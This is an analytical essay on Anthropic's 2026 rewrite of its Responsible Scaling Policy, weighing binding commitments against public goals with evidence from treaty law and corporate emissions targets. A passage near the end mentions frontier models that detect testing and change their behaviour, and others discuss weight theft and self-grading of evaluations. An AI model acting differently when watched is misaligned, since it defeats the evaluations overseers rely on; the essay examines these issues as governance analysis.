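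Karnofsky thinks the ASL-3 standard had mixed effects on Anthropic's security. He welcomes how it made the company build up its security capacity faster. But it also concentrated the effort on a few measures, especially egress bandwidth controls, which make it harder to steal a large file by limiting how quickly data can leave the company's systems. He considers these controls a reasonable bet, but worries that they took attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

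Staff also disagreed about what the standard demanded. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that easier standard even without the bandwidth controls. When the company turned to the next level, which people generally took to mean protection against states, staff lost their sense of urgency. The goal was so distant that they seemed to have a choice between projects that were unlikely to succeed and ordinary incremental work.

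Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable, and likely to remain worthwhile. While drafting the Roadmap, he and his colleagues asked whether the people who would do the work thought each goal was feasible, and when Anthropic might regret committing to it. He accepts that a company cannot choose goals this way and also derive them from what would make the risk low. A developer could therefore meet all its goals and still be far from safe.

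A company that can rewrite its goals may also avoid being embarrassed by them. Karnofsky answers a similar complaint about the RSP by pointing out that he began pushing for version 3 in February 2025, a year before it appeared. But that was a rewrite of the whole policy, and Roadmap goals are much easier to change. The archive of old goals offers some protection, because a revision can itself embarrass the company if someone reads the archive and cares. Mowshowitz is less hopeful and thinks Anthropic now has only statements of intent, not commitments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who argues that a company cannot make firm commitments while it is still trying out different ones.

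Embarrassment also depends on who works at the company. Karnofsky says that RSPs work mostly through employees who take them seriously, and he never expected them to improve a company where nobody values safety. He hopes outsiders will compare the roadmaps and Risk Reports that companies publish and press careless companies to match careful ones. How much pressure they exert will depend on how worried people are about AI.

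### Promises about an unpredictable future

A binding promise discourages bad decisions later if its author anticipated the circumstances correctly, but otherwise it gets in the way of good ones. Karnofsky now thinks good binding promises are harder to write than he once believed. A bad one diverts the people who care most about safety from more important work, tempts others to satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose, and can turn people against safety rules in general.

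His example is the assumption that a model would at some point cross a recognisable line into danger. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. According to Anthropic, the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

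A promise to pause at the threshold could therefore have taken effect when Anthropic was unable to convince anyone else to stop. Karnofsky thinks a pause then would have looked like a false alarm, and he doubts it would have done much good while rivals continued.

Governments face similar uncertainty when they negotiate treaties. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares exit clauses to insurance policies. Governments will accept deeper obligations if they can leave when an agreement turns out badly, and flexible terms let them adjust a promise that proves too demanding instead of violating it. But if leaving is too easy, they leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this put less effort into complying. In a study Helfer cites, 60% of 142 randomly selected treaties had an exit clause. The most common kind requires advance notice, usually six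 or 12 months. Anthropic, by contrast, can publish a new version of its RSP on the day it takes effect.

Helfer's analysis suggests another response to uncertainty: keep the promise but limit when it can be abandoned. Anthropic's previous RSP had an escape clause of roughly this kind. If a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Karnofsky doubted that using the clause would alarm anyone and feared it would instead teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient enough. He also thought that staff could not work to the old requirements and the new Roadmap at once. But he conceded that keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause would not obviously have been a mistake.

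Flexibility also leaves decisions to people under commercial pressure, which is what a binding promise is supposed to guard against. Karnofsky acknowledges this worry, but wants outsiders to judge each revision on its merits rather than presume that a loosened promise is a bad sign. That is hard to do, because outsiders can usually tell whether a company has kept a promise but rarely have the evidence to judge whether it had good reasons for changing one.

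Anthropic's release pause in November 2026 gives some support to the case for flexibility, because it shows that a company can hold back after dropping a promise to do so. Karnofsky had not expected such a policy to make any frontier developer slow down significantly on its own. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at real cost. The pause is too recent to meet that test, and no evidence yet connects it to the Roadmap's goals.

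### The temptation to understate capabilities

Under the old RSP, Anthropic tested its own models and faced the consequences of an unwelcome result. Karnofsky thought that if the company had found that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, because he saw no other plausible way to protect the weights from states in time. He felt enormous pressure on the company to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track, though he does not think it made unreasonable judgements. He thinks Risk Reports relieve some of this pressure because their purpose is to describe the risk, however high it is, and a bad finding does not automatically lead to a pause.

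The company in the example of the stolen weights could face the same temptation. Suppose it has promised to stop training any model that can design new cyberweapons until it can protect its weights from states, which will take three years. Its tests of the latest model are ambiguous. If the staff classify the model as dangerous, the company must stop training it for three years, but if they ask for another round of tests, training can continue for now without anybody lying. If protecting the weights from states were only a goal, the staff could report that the model was probably dangerous without stopping its training.

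But the temptation arises because the company grades its own models, and an outside examiner could reduce it without weakening the requirement. Karnofsky favours outside review, but explains why Anthropic was slow to commit to it. The company had almost no experience with such reviews, and reviewers without ties to its staff were hard to find. Anthropic also could not easily answer unfair criticism in public, because much of the evidence would be confidential. These obstacles now look smaller, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun working with embedded outside evaluators.

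Karnofsky's argument here is also in tension with his argument about embarrassment. If embarrassment is strong enough to make a company pursue its goals, it may be strong enough to make the company report its progress too favorably. The best reply is that a company will distort the evidence more to avoid a halt than to avoid bad press. That is plausible, but it means replacing requirements with goals makes honest reporting easier partly by reducing the pressure to act.

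### Why binding promises tend to be shallow

International lawyers have studied a related trade-off between how firmly an agreement binds its members and how much it requires of them. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) separates an agreement's legal form from its substance (how much it requires states to change) and its structure (how it provides for monitoring and responding to failures). Substance and structure come in degrees, while an agreement is either legally binding or not. A binding treaty can therefore require less change than a non-binding agreement.

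*Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (Bodansky, Carnegie Council, 2015) explains that an agreement's effect depends on its ambition, how many states take part and how far they comply. Legal force probably improves compliance, because legislatures usually have to approve treaties, which signals wider support at home, and because other governments judge a breach of law more harshly than a broken political promise. But because governments take legal promises more seriously, they may promise less or stay out altogether.

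*How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* uses the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, to illustrate how undemanding a promise can be. The protocol measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. Russia's emissions had already fallen enormously since then because the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia could meet its target with little further effort. Counting how many states kept their promises would not reveal how easy Russia's was to keep.

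A separate goal lets a company describe what is needed without having to guarantee it. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Instead, it published demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Karnofsky says these are the best he could currently offer a government that asked what regulation would keep the risks low.

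Non-binding promises can also change behaviour. Bodansky considers the Helsinki declaration of 1975 one of the most successful human rights instruments, although its signatories explicitly chose not to make it law. Regular review conferences focused international attention on the Soviet bloc's record and gave campaigners there something to organise around. Anthropic's Roadmap is also non-binding, but its structure is much weaker because the company grades itself. Helsinki is therefore better evidence for goals that outsiders regularly review than for public goals in general.

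The trade-off is uncertain. Legal force can make governments more ambitious, because each can be more confident that the others will do their part. Bodansky reports that two decades of research had not settled how much legal form matters, since a proper test would need agreements that differ only in legal form.

A company can also easily set ambitious goals that do not bind it. Karnofsky recognises that regulators may dismiss Anthropic's recommendations as empty talk because the company does not plan to follow them on its own, and may also conclude that they cannot leave safety to the companies. He thinks there is truth in both reactions, and would rather regulators see that than have Anthropic keep up a misleading promise.

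### Honesty about constraints

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI first reacted rather negatively to version 3 but became more positive after studying it. In their analysis, Anthropic had three options if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause as promised and fall behind other developers. It could keep the promise but invoke the escape clause, which would give it an incentive to argue that its models added little to the overall danger, even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and introduce other measures. Williams and Freund prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company will not keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

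They also see the Roadmap as an improvement on the old policy's vague standards. That policy mentioned ASL-4 protections without clearly defining them or explaining in any detail how Anthropic would achieve them. The Roadmap sets out concrete near-term steps, so readers can better judge whether the plans are realistic and whether the company is making progress. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards, if it has strong evidence of them and can match them at a comparable cost. This promise could raise Anthropic's minimum over time, although the increase would depend on its rivals' actions, not its own goals.

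Even Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its old promises, and he thinks breaking them openly shows more integrity than breaking them quietly later. But he thinks the company still has to answer for promises that others relied on. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

Anthropic could honestly promise more than it has so far, even if honesty requires it to promise only what it will do. Williams and Freund suggest that it could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, or require the board's approval before it releases models above a certain capability. A company decides how many people work on securing its weights, so it can promise to maintain that number even if it cannot be sure the weights will be safe from every state by a given date.

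## The case that goals cover for weak minimums

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that a company can combine minimum requirements with stretch goals, but only if some of its commitments are hard. He finds no hard commitments in version 3 of Anthropic's policy. If he is right, Anthropic's goals have taken the place of a minimum, and a reader impressed by the long list of goals with dates may not notice.

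### What counts as a hard commitment

Mowshowitz considers a commitment hard only if the company cannot change it whenever convenient. He offers to stop putting the word in quotation marks once Anthropic clearly identifies promises that it can change only through a slower, defined procedure. The RSP requires the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, but it sets no waiting period. Karnofsky's rewrite took a year, but smaller revisions have been much faster. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, 27 days after version 3.2.

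The RSP contains minimum requirements in the sense used here, such as the rule that ASL-3 protections may not become weaker. Mowshowitz calls these soft commitments. He thinks the most important are the Risk Reports, the duty to maintain a Roadmap, and the points at which senior people can refuse to go ahead. None of them blocks a release automatically. He also worries that Anthropic no longer has to stay able to pause, and that a company unprepared to pause will not seriously consider it. The release pause of November 2026 suggests Anthropic has kept at least some of that ability.

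Mowshowitz's sharpest criticism is of the "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends developers make at each threshold. Anthropic presumably decides whether its own argument is strong, and a company that badly wants to proceed can always convince itself. Even readers who trust Anthropic with that decision may not want Meta or xAI to make it for themselves. He concedes that a government with a veto over releases could abuse it to pressure companies. He has no solution, but thinks the requirements need to be more concrete until there is a judge people can trust.

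Mowshowitz also doubts that the goals are ambitious enough. At the automated-research threshold, both Anthropic's plan and its recommendations concentrate on theft, misuse and dangerous tendencies in the models. He thinks the central danger is the speed of progress, because models could improve their successors so quickly that safety methods stop working. In his view, a developer could achieve every goal and still be unprepared for that danger.

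### Promises that other people relied on

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Karnofsky posted his essay, argued in the comments that a promise is not a commitment if its author can change it at any time. He imagined assuring a user that his site's privacy policy forbade sharing private messages with outsiders, then changing the policy a week later and sharing them. The user would feel cheated even though the policy had always allowed changes.

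Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Mowshowitz quotes a public exchange in which a critic complained that the first RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read it. After version 3 appeared, Hubinger explained that he had been defending the clarity of the text and had not claimed that it would never change. That is a fair reading of his words, but the critic wanted to know when Anthropic would actually pause, and nobody can learn that from a clear rule unless the rule is still in force when the time comes.

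Another commenter, aysja, said the rewrite broke a meaningful promise that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who acted on it. Another critic, Ruben Bloom, says that in 2022 Anthropic employees defended their work by telling him the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that once it abandoned that position, the RSP became the reason to worry less. His account doesn't show that either assurance changed anyone's plans.

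Habryka thinks a security promise by Anthropic led people to the wrong strategy. He had often argued with people who wanted to build powerful AI before China did. When he told them that China would steal the weights, they answered that Anthropic had committed to withstanding state hackers, so it must be possible. Habryka considered the promise unachievable. If he is right, it did harm years before Anthropic had to keep it. A goal published with an honest estimate of its chances would have been less misleading.

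Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, concedes much of the criticism. He says the first RSP and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look far more ironclad than version 3 does. He calls this poor judgement and counts himself among those at fault. When the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people concerned about safety, Thomas agreed that the commitments had played some role. He also disclosed that staff could follow early discussions of something like version 3 from January 2025, more than a year before the public saw it.

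Anthropic's defenders point out that the old policy always allowed revision and had an escape clause. But according to GovAI, the clause in the first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened it to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Someone who joined the company in 2023 therefore relied on a firmer policy than the one Anthropic replaced in 2026.

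Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, because it was unworkable. But he complains that Anthropic enjoyed the benefits of a firm promise and should now face the consequences of breaking it. Mowshowitz adds that public anger was what enforced the old commitments, and criticises Karnofsky for treating that anger as another reason to get rid of them. This is a problem for Karnofsky's case for goals, which also depends on embarrassment hurting companies.

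### The argument in four steps

Most of these complaints concern promises that Anthropic has dropped. The critics' argument can be extended to the goals that replaced them:

1. A company earns credit when it announces a goal, long before anyone can tell whether it will succeed.
2. The company chooses the goal, grades its own progress and can edit the goal.
3. Outsiders pay more attention to the goal and less to the minimum.
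4. Because few people press for a higher minimum, it stays at what the company already does.

Readers can check who sets and grades a company's goals from its own documents alone. Whether the claims about credit, attention and pressure are true depends on how employees, investors, journalists and managers behave.

Thomas's concession suggests that safety promises do earn credit, at least with recruits. But those recruits thought the promises were minimum requirements. When Anthropic replaced the requirements with goals, it received little praise. Mowshowitz says almost all the mainstream coverage described a retreat, including a *Wall Street Journal* headline that Anthropic "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". So there is better evidence that companies earn credit for firm-sounding promises than for openly labelled goals. A company that had never promised anything stronger might be received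 more warmly for publishing the same Roadmap.

Anthropic sets and grades its own goals, and GovAI worries that it will be "grading its own homework". Rost (2026) offers a stricter standard in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which rates six arrangements for governing AI on six criteria from political theory, including accountability. The arrangements range from the oversight of criminal sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments. To judge accountability, Rost follows Bovens and asks whether information, debate and judgement all work in practice, with an independent forum and a record of enforcement.

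He gives American regulation of medical devices that use AI his top rating for accountability. The Food and Drug Administration reviews devices before sale and keeps a database of reported harms. Its advisory committees allow for debate, and it can order recalls or withdraw authorization. Anthropic's Roadmap provides information and invites debate, but no independent body can impose consequences if the company misses a goal. Corporate climate pledges offer more evidence on whether the press, investors or customers impose consequences anyway.

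Rost rates voluntary commitments as the weakest of the six institutional designs. The ratings are one person's judgements, and he acknowledges that his sample cannot separate the effects of weak institutions from those of highly capable AI. After all, companies chose to make their commitments voluntary.

Events in 2026 partly contradict the claim about attention. When version 3 came out, critics argued mostly about the lost promise to pause. Thomas expected them to neglect whether the new policy was good, and urged them to complain about the ambiguities in the Roadmap. So at least at first, the goals did not distract people from the weaker minimum.

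But the rewrite may also have damaged the minimum by making it less believable. Thomas described Anthropic as "committed" under version 3 to further reporting on its internal models, one of the policy's firmer duties. Habryka objected that Anthropic was only "intending" to report, since it had disowned the usual social meaning of a commitment. Jackson feared that states would come to treat their strict treaty obligations as aspirations. Here the audience has started to treat a company's obligations that way, and a company gets less credit for a real minimum if nobody believes in it.

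Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's safety policy has focused from the start on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. A higher minimum would not satisfy her if it still covered only catastrophes.

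The claim that the minimum stays where it is fits Anthropic's existing safeguards fairly well. ASL-3 protections had been in place for nine months when version 3 required the company to maintain them. GovAI stresses that the rewrite did not lower any existing safeguards, which is an important point in Anthropic's favour. But it did lower the level of protection that Anthropic would owe as its models improved. The old policy started from demanding future safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic now starts from a lower level and adds stronger safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

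Anthropic also removed the threshold at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy keeps only a higher threshold for automated research, where it recommends that the industry make an equivalent argument. GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet its remaining unilateral commitments.

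Anthropic raised its minimum for disclosure, however. GovAI knew of no other frontier developer that gave such structured explanations of its decisions to proceed, including decisions about internal models. Anthropic might have disclosed some of this anyway, since GovAI notes that the reports broadly resemble the disclosures expected of developers under California's law and the European Union's code of practice.

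None of this shows that the goals caused the minimum for safeguards to stay low. Anthropic says it dropped its promise to pause because of competition, and it might have done so without publishing a Roadmap. Google DeepMind's framework also has no ratchet, even though the company does not publish a graded list of dated goals. To prove that goals provide cover, critics would need to find people who would have pressed for a higher minimum if the goals had not satisfied them. The critics quoted here are not examples, because the goals clearly did not satisfy them.

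### Laws that promise too much

John Dwyer's *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990) describes a similar problem in American environmental law. A section of the Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants and limit their emissions, leaving "an ample margin of safety" to protect public health. Scientists could not identify a safe dose for many substances that cause cancer, so a literal reading seemed to require zero emissions, which could have closed whole industries. Legislators could take credit for refusing to trade lives for money, while the agency had to deal with the consequences. In 20 years the EPA regulated only seven pollutants under the section.

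This history supports the critics' claim that people can get credit for announcing a promise that then achieves little. But the law imposed a binding requirement, not a stretch goal. Listing a pollutant triggered a duty that looked impossible to fulfil, so the EPA had a reason not to list it. Karnofsky described the same temptation under the old RSP. Dwyer's example is therefore at least as much a warning against unrealistic minimums as against ambitious goals. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to base its first round of standards on what the cleanest plants already achieved.

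In *Implementing Federal Environmental Policies: The Limits of Aspirational Commands* (1978), James Henderson and Richard Pearson argued that laws telling people to strive for something have little force over those who do not share the aim. A court can check whether an official wrote a required report on a project's environmental effects, but it cannot easily check whether the official took those effects seriously.

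Anthropic's promise to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because the company cannot reach it has the same limitation. An outsider can see that the goal changed but has to take the company's word for the reason. The promise may still work if the staff care about the goal, but it would do little otherwise. Karnofsky now expects such policies to have most of their effect through staff who care about the goals.

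### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that more than 1,000 people signed it within a week. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the signatories rarely agree about AI. Safety researchers signed alongside accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible.

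The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Constantin reports that the accompanying announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), cites the February rewrite and the loss of the unilateral commitments to pause. It also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

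The charge about branding repeats the claim about credit, but applies it to investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the weaker policy evidently did not put investors off. That doesn't show that they were paying for safety promises, since they may just have wanted a share in a successful AI business. "Quietly" is hard to defend as a description of the February rewrite, because Anthropic announced it and Karnofsky published a long explanation the same day.

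Anthropic had answered the charge about pausing when it released version 3. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn and said that stopping its training of models would not help anyone. He promised that Anthropic would do as well as its competitors or better if all of them were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz replied that matching the least responsible major rival is no comfort, although he expected Anthropic to choose to do much better. Twelve days after the statement appeared, Anthropic announced its pause in releases.

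Mowshowitz has a more mixed view of the company than the signatories, who are wholly negative. He thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) had credited the company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* with taking bold stands, sometimes at substantial sacrifice, and with a relatively strong safety culture that he still considered inadequate.

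### Whether an admitted gap is a form of cover

The layout of the RSP is the strongest evidence against the critics' argument. Anthropic prints its own plan beside what it thinks the whole industry should do, so anyone can see where it promises less than it considers necessary. A company trying to hide weak minimums would have little reason to publish that comparison. Khlaaf accuses Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety", which is almost the opposite of saying that the new policy provides one.

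Mowshowitz himself uses the table's recommendations, which are Anthropic's stretch goal, as a standard for judging the company. He reasons that if they describe what would keep the world safe, then anything less from Anthropic is insufficient by its own account. He also notes that Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for some thresholds, and infers that it does not expect to meet the others. He agrees with Peter Wildeford, another commentator, that if Anthropic fails to follow its own recommendations even while it leads the field, its experiment in voluntary self-government has largely failed.

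Thomas thinks this kind of criticism is an improvement. He says that under the first RSP, Anthropic was held accountable for keeping fixed commitments but got too little feedback on whether they were useful. Version 3 relies more on outsiders to judge the substance and gives them more detail.

But outsiders can judge the substance only if what they read is accurate. Rost argues that disclosure works well when the only obstacle is secrecy. For example, some American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is hardly more accurate than untrained volunteers, and a statistician could assess its method if the owner disclosed it. Frontier models are harder to assess because some can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. A developer could publish everything it knows about such a model and still understate how far its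 safeguards fall short of the danger.

An honest admission may also do harm elsewhere. GovAI fears that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like a Roadmap or Risk Reports. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

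Anthropic could meet part of Mowshowitz's objection without promising stronger safeguards. It could promise six months' notice before lowering a minimum, as many treaties require before a state withdraws. Critics would then have time to object while the old rule still applied, and employees who had joined because of it could decide whether to stay.

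## Whether anyone pays for missing a goal

Karnofsky's case for public goals assumes that missing one hurts the company. His critics think a company gets credit for announcing a goal and suffers little for missing it. AI safety goals are too recent to show who is right, but thousands of companies have set public targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and many of the deadlines have passed. Like Anthropic's Roadmap goals, most of these targets are voluntary, and the companies can change them.

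### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

The most direct evidence comes from *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, by Jiang, Kim and Lu, published in *Nature Climate Change* in January 2025. They searched the records of CDP, an organisation that collects climate data from companies, for emissions targets that ended in 2020. The targets had to run for more than three years and cover more than 80% of a company's direct emissions (Scope 1) or of the emissions from energy it bought (Scope 2). They found 1,041 companies with such targets. Together they directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5% of the world's annual total. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

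The researchers classified each target from the companies' own reports. A target counted as achieved if the company reported reaching it, and as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 but had fallen short. It counted as disappeared if the company stopped mentioning it before 2021 without reaching it, while still sending other data to CDP.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received media coverage of the outcome |
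|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A company with several targets went into the "failed" row if it failed any of them, but into the "disappeared" row only if it had not achieved or failed any other target. The "disappeared" row therefore leaves out companies that met one target and silently dropped another.

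Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that in 2017 Finnair promised to lower the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. In 2020 its financial statements did not mention that target and instead contained two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

Most companies that dropped a target would probably have missed it, though some had replaced it with a more ambitious one. Jiang and his co-authors could compare targets that were a fixed amount of emissions with what the companies emitted in 2020, and 63.2% of these companies would have missed. If the same proportion held for all 320 companies that dropped a target, about 200 missed one without reporting it, more than twice as many as reported a failure. The pandemic does not explain most of the dropped targets, because only 15% of them were dropped in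 2020.

### What happened to the companies that failed

The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their goals. Only 26 of the 78 acknowledged the miss, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". The three companies whose failures were reported in the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, had all admitted them before the coverage.

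Jiang and colleagues then looked for penalties. They measured whether share prices moved unusually in the three days around the release of the CDP data, the company's own report or a news story. They also checked whether shareholders filed more environmental proposals, whether media coverage became more hostile, and whether two rating agencies lowered the company's environmental scores. For these last three measures, they compared changes at companies that missed their targets with changes at those that met them. They found no statistically significant penalty in the main tests. In a further test, they found that one of the agencies, MSCI, gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

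Companies had benefited from announcing the same targets. Their long-term media sentiment and their scores from both agencies improved significantly, although their share prices did not. The news covered 89 companies for setting a target and 51 for its outcome. This supports the critics' claim about early credit better than anything in AI companies' record so far. Companies that first set targets in later years also tended to have worse environmental records, as one would expect if some had noticed that missing a target had no consequences.

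Kraft Heinz and FedEx, two of the companies that admitted failure, may have suffered for it. News headlines reported their missed targets, and over roughly the next two weeks their shares did worse than the market would have predicted, by 5.8% and 4.2% respectively. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases cannot rule out other causes, but they suggest that failure can hurt a company when people hear about it, and that keeping quiet is safer. Alison Taylor, a business school professor, told Trellis, a sustainability news site, that professionals in the field sometimes privately call emissions targets "stealth marketing".

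### How far the evidence reaches

Investors and journalists mostly failed to notice missed targets, so the study doesn't show how they would have reacted if they had noticed. Companies whose emissions received more press coverage achieved their targets more often and dropped them less often, and the pattern was similar for companies in countries with a freer press. This is consistent with scrutiny helping, but well-run companies may also attract more coverage.

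Companies under more pressure, in countries with carbon pricing or compulsory environmental disclosure, were less likely to achieve their targets, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. The researchers suggest that these companies may have found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it publicly.

The study found no significant penalty, but it may have been too small to detect one. Its test of share price responses to announcements covered only 90 companies and found no clear effect. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), by the same researchers, examined 2,417 announcements and found that shares fell by an average of 0.235% over five days, or about $24 million for a company worth $10 billion. A penalty of this size for failure could easily go undetected among 88 companies.

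The companies also set these targets when climate pledges attracted less attention than they do now. Many targets may have been easy, since more than 60% of the companies met theirs, though the researchers found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the company missed it. They also tested whether investors had reacted earlier, whether people had excused failures because of the pandemic, and whether emissions mattered too little in some industries. None of these explained the missing penalties. But the researchers could not observe penalties inside companies, such as a lost bonus, and these are a large part of what Karnofsky expects to work.

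The 633 successes do not show that the targets worked either. A company may have set a target for cuts it already planned, or cut emissions because a government required it to. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, stress that voluntary cuts are hard to separate from those caused by policy.

### Newer climate targets

Later targets are more ambitious and extend further into the future, often to net zero emissions by 2050. *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) compared companies that had adopted a long-term net zero target with companies that had not, and found little evidence that adoption led to large or immediate emissions cuts. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Net Zero Tracker, 2025) found that only 90 of 1,245 companies (7%) met its basic requirements for a credible target.

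Progress on nearer deadlines is also uneven. In *Emission Impossible*, Tonello presents a July 2026 report by the Conference Board, a business research group. Among S&P 500 companies with a target for direct emissions, 58% reported emissions in 2025 that were no lower than in 2021. They may still meet their targets, but only 24% of corporate sustainability executives in a poll were confident about most of their goals.

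Many companies are changing their climate targets before they can miss them. Helen Tatlow, who runs the data for Net Zero Tracker, collected examples in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (2026). The bank UBS postponed a target from 2025 to 2035 and disclosed this on page 44 of a report, saying it had "replaced" the old one. Shell disclosed in small print on page 49 that it had weakened a 2030 target and dropped one for 2035. Wells Fargo reported in a dropdown menu on its website that it had ended its targets for emissions by suppliers and customers. Investors have trouble following such changes too, according to Climate Action 100+'s *What GHG Target Regressions in the U.S. Mean for Investors*.

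A company may have a good reason to revise a target, such as better data or the discovery that a technology it counted on is not ready. But readers can't judge the reason for a revision they don't know about. Tatlow recommends that companies keep their old targets public and make changes as visible as the original announcements.

### When investors did respond

Investors sometimes respond to a target long before its deadline. In the study of 2,417 announcements, share prices fell more when a company's promise looked credible, for example because an outside firm had checked its emissions data. Companies with larger falls later cut their emissions intensity by more. The researchers infer that investors could tell which companies meant to spend money on their targets, and disliked the expense. If so, share prices fell because companies were sincere, not because they had missed a target. However,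 Islam's *Net Zero Emission Target Adoption as Market Signal* found that investors on average welcomed net zero targets, so the direction of the reaction is disputed.

In the same study, among companies whose shares fell on the announcement, only those that linked executives' pay to environmental or social results later cut emissions significantly. Companies that already intended to cut emissions may have been more willing to accept such pay schemes, so the pay may not have caused the cuts. Still, the result gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a goal works through performance reviews and annoyed bosses, provided that the company attaches consequences to it.

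A company can also write a financial penalty for failure into a contract. The Italian energy company Enel sold sustainability-linked bonds, which pay investors more interest if the issuer misses a stated target. Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* reports that after Enel missed its 2023 emissions target, the interest rate on five bonds worth €5.75 billion rose by a quarter of a percentage point, or about €14 million a year. The miss also affected dollar bonds worth $4.75 billion. Another Italian energy company, A2A, triggered a quarter-point increase in 2025, according to Net Zero Investor.

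These bonds show that a company can owe money for missing a stretch goal without the goal becoming a minimum requirement. Enel was free to miss its target as long as it paid extra interest. But IEEFA, an energy research institute, had called the possible extra interest insignificant to Enel's finances. The bondholders also had little reason to press Enel to meet the target, since they earned more if it failed. After several such misses, issuers are expected to choose more realistic targets, according to IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough*.

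### Courts and regulators

Courts and regulators have also penalized companies for making misleading statements about goals, rather than for missing them. On 23 October 2025, a Paris court ruled against the oil company TotalEnergies over its "ambition" to become carbon neutral by 2050. The company had argued that the statement was only aspirational. As Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) explains, the court decided that consumers would understand the statement as a concrete commitment, whichever word the company used. TotalEnergies had misled them by relying on undisclosed scenarios. The court did not judge whether those scenarios were credible.

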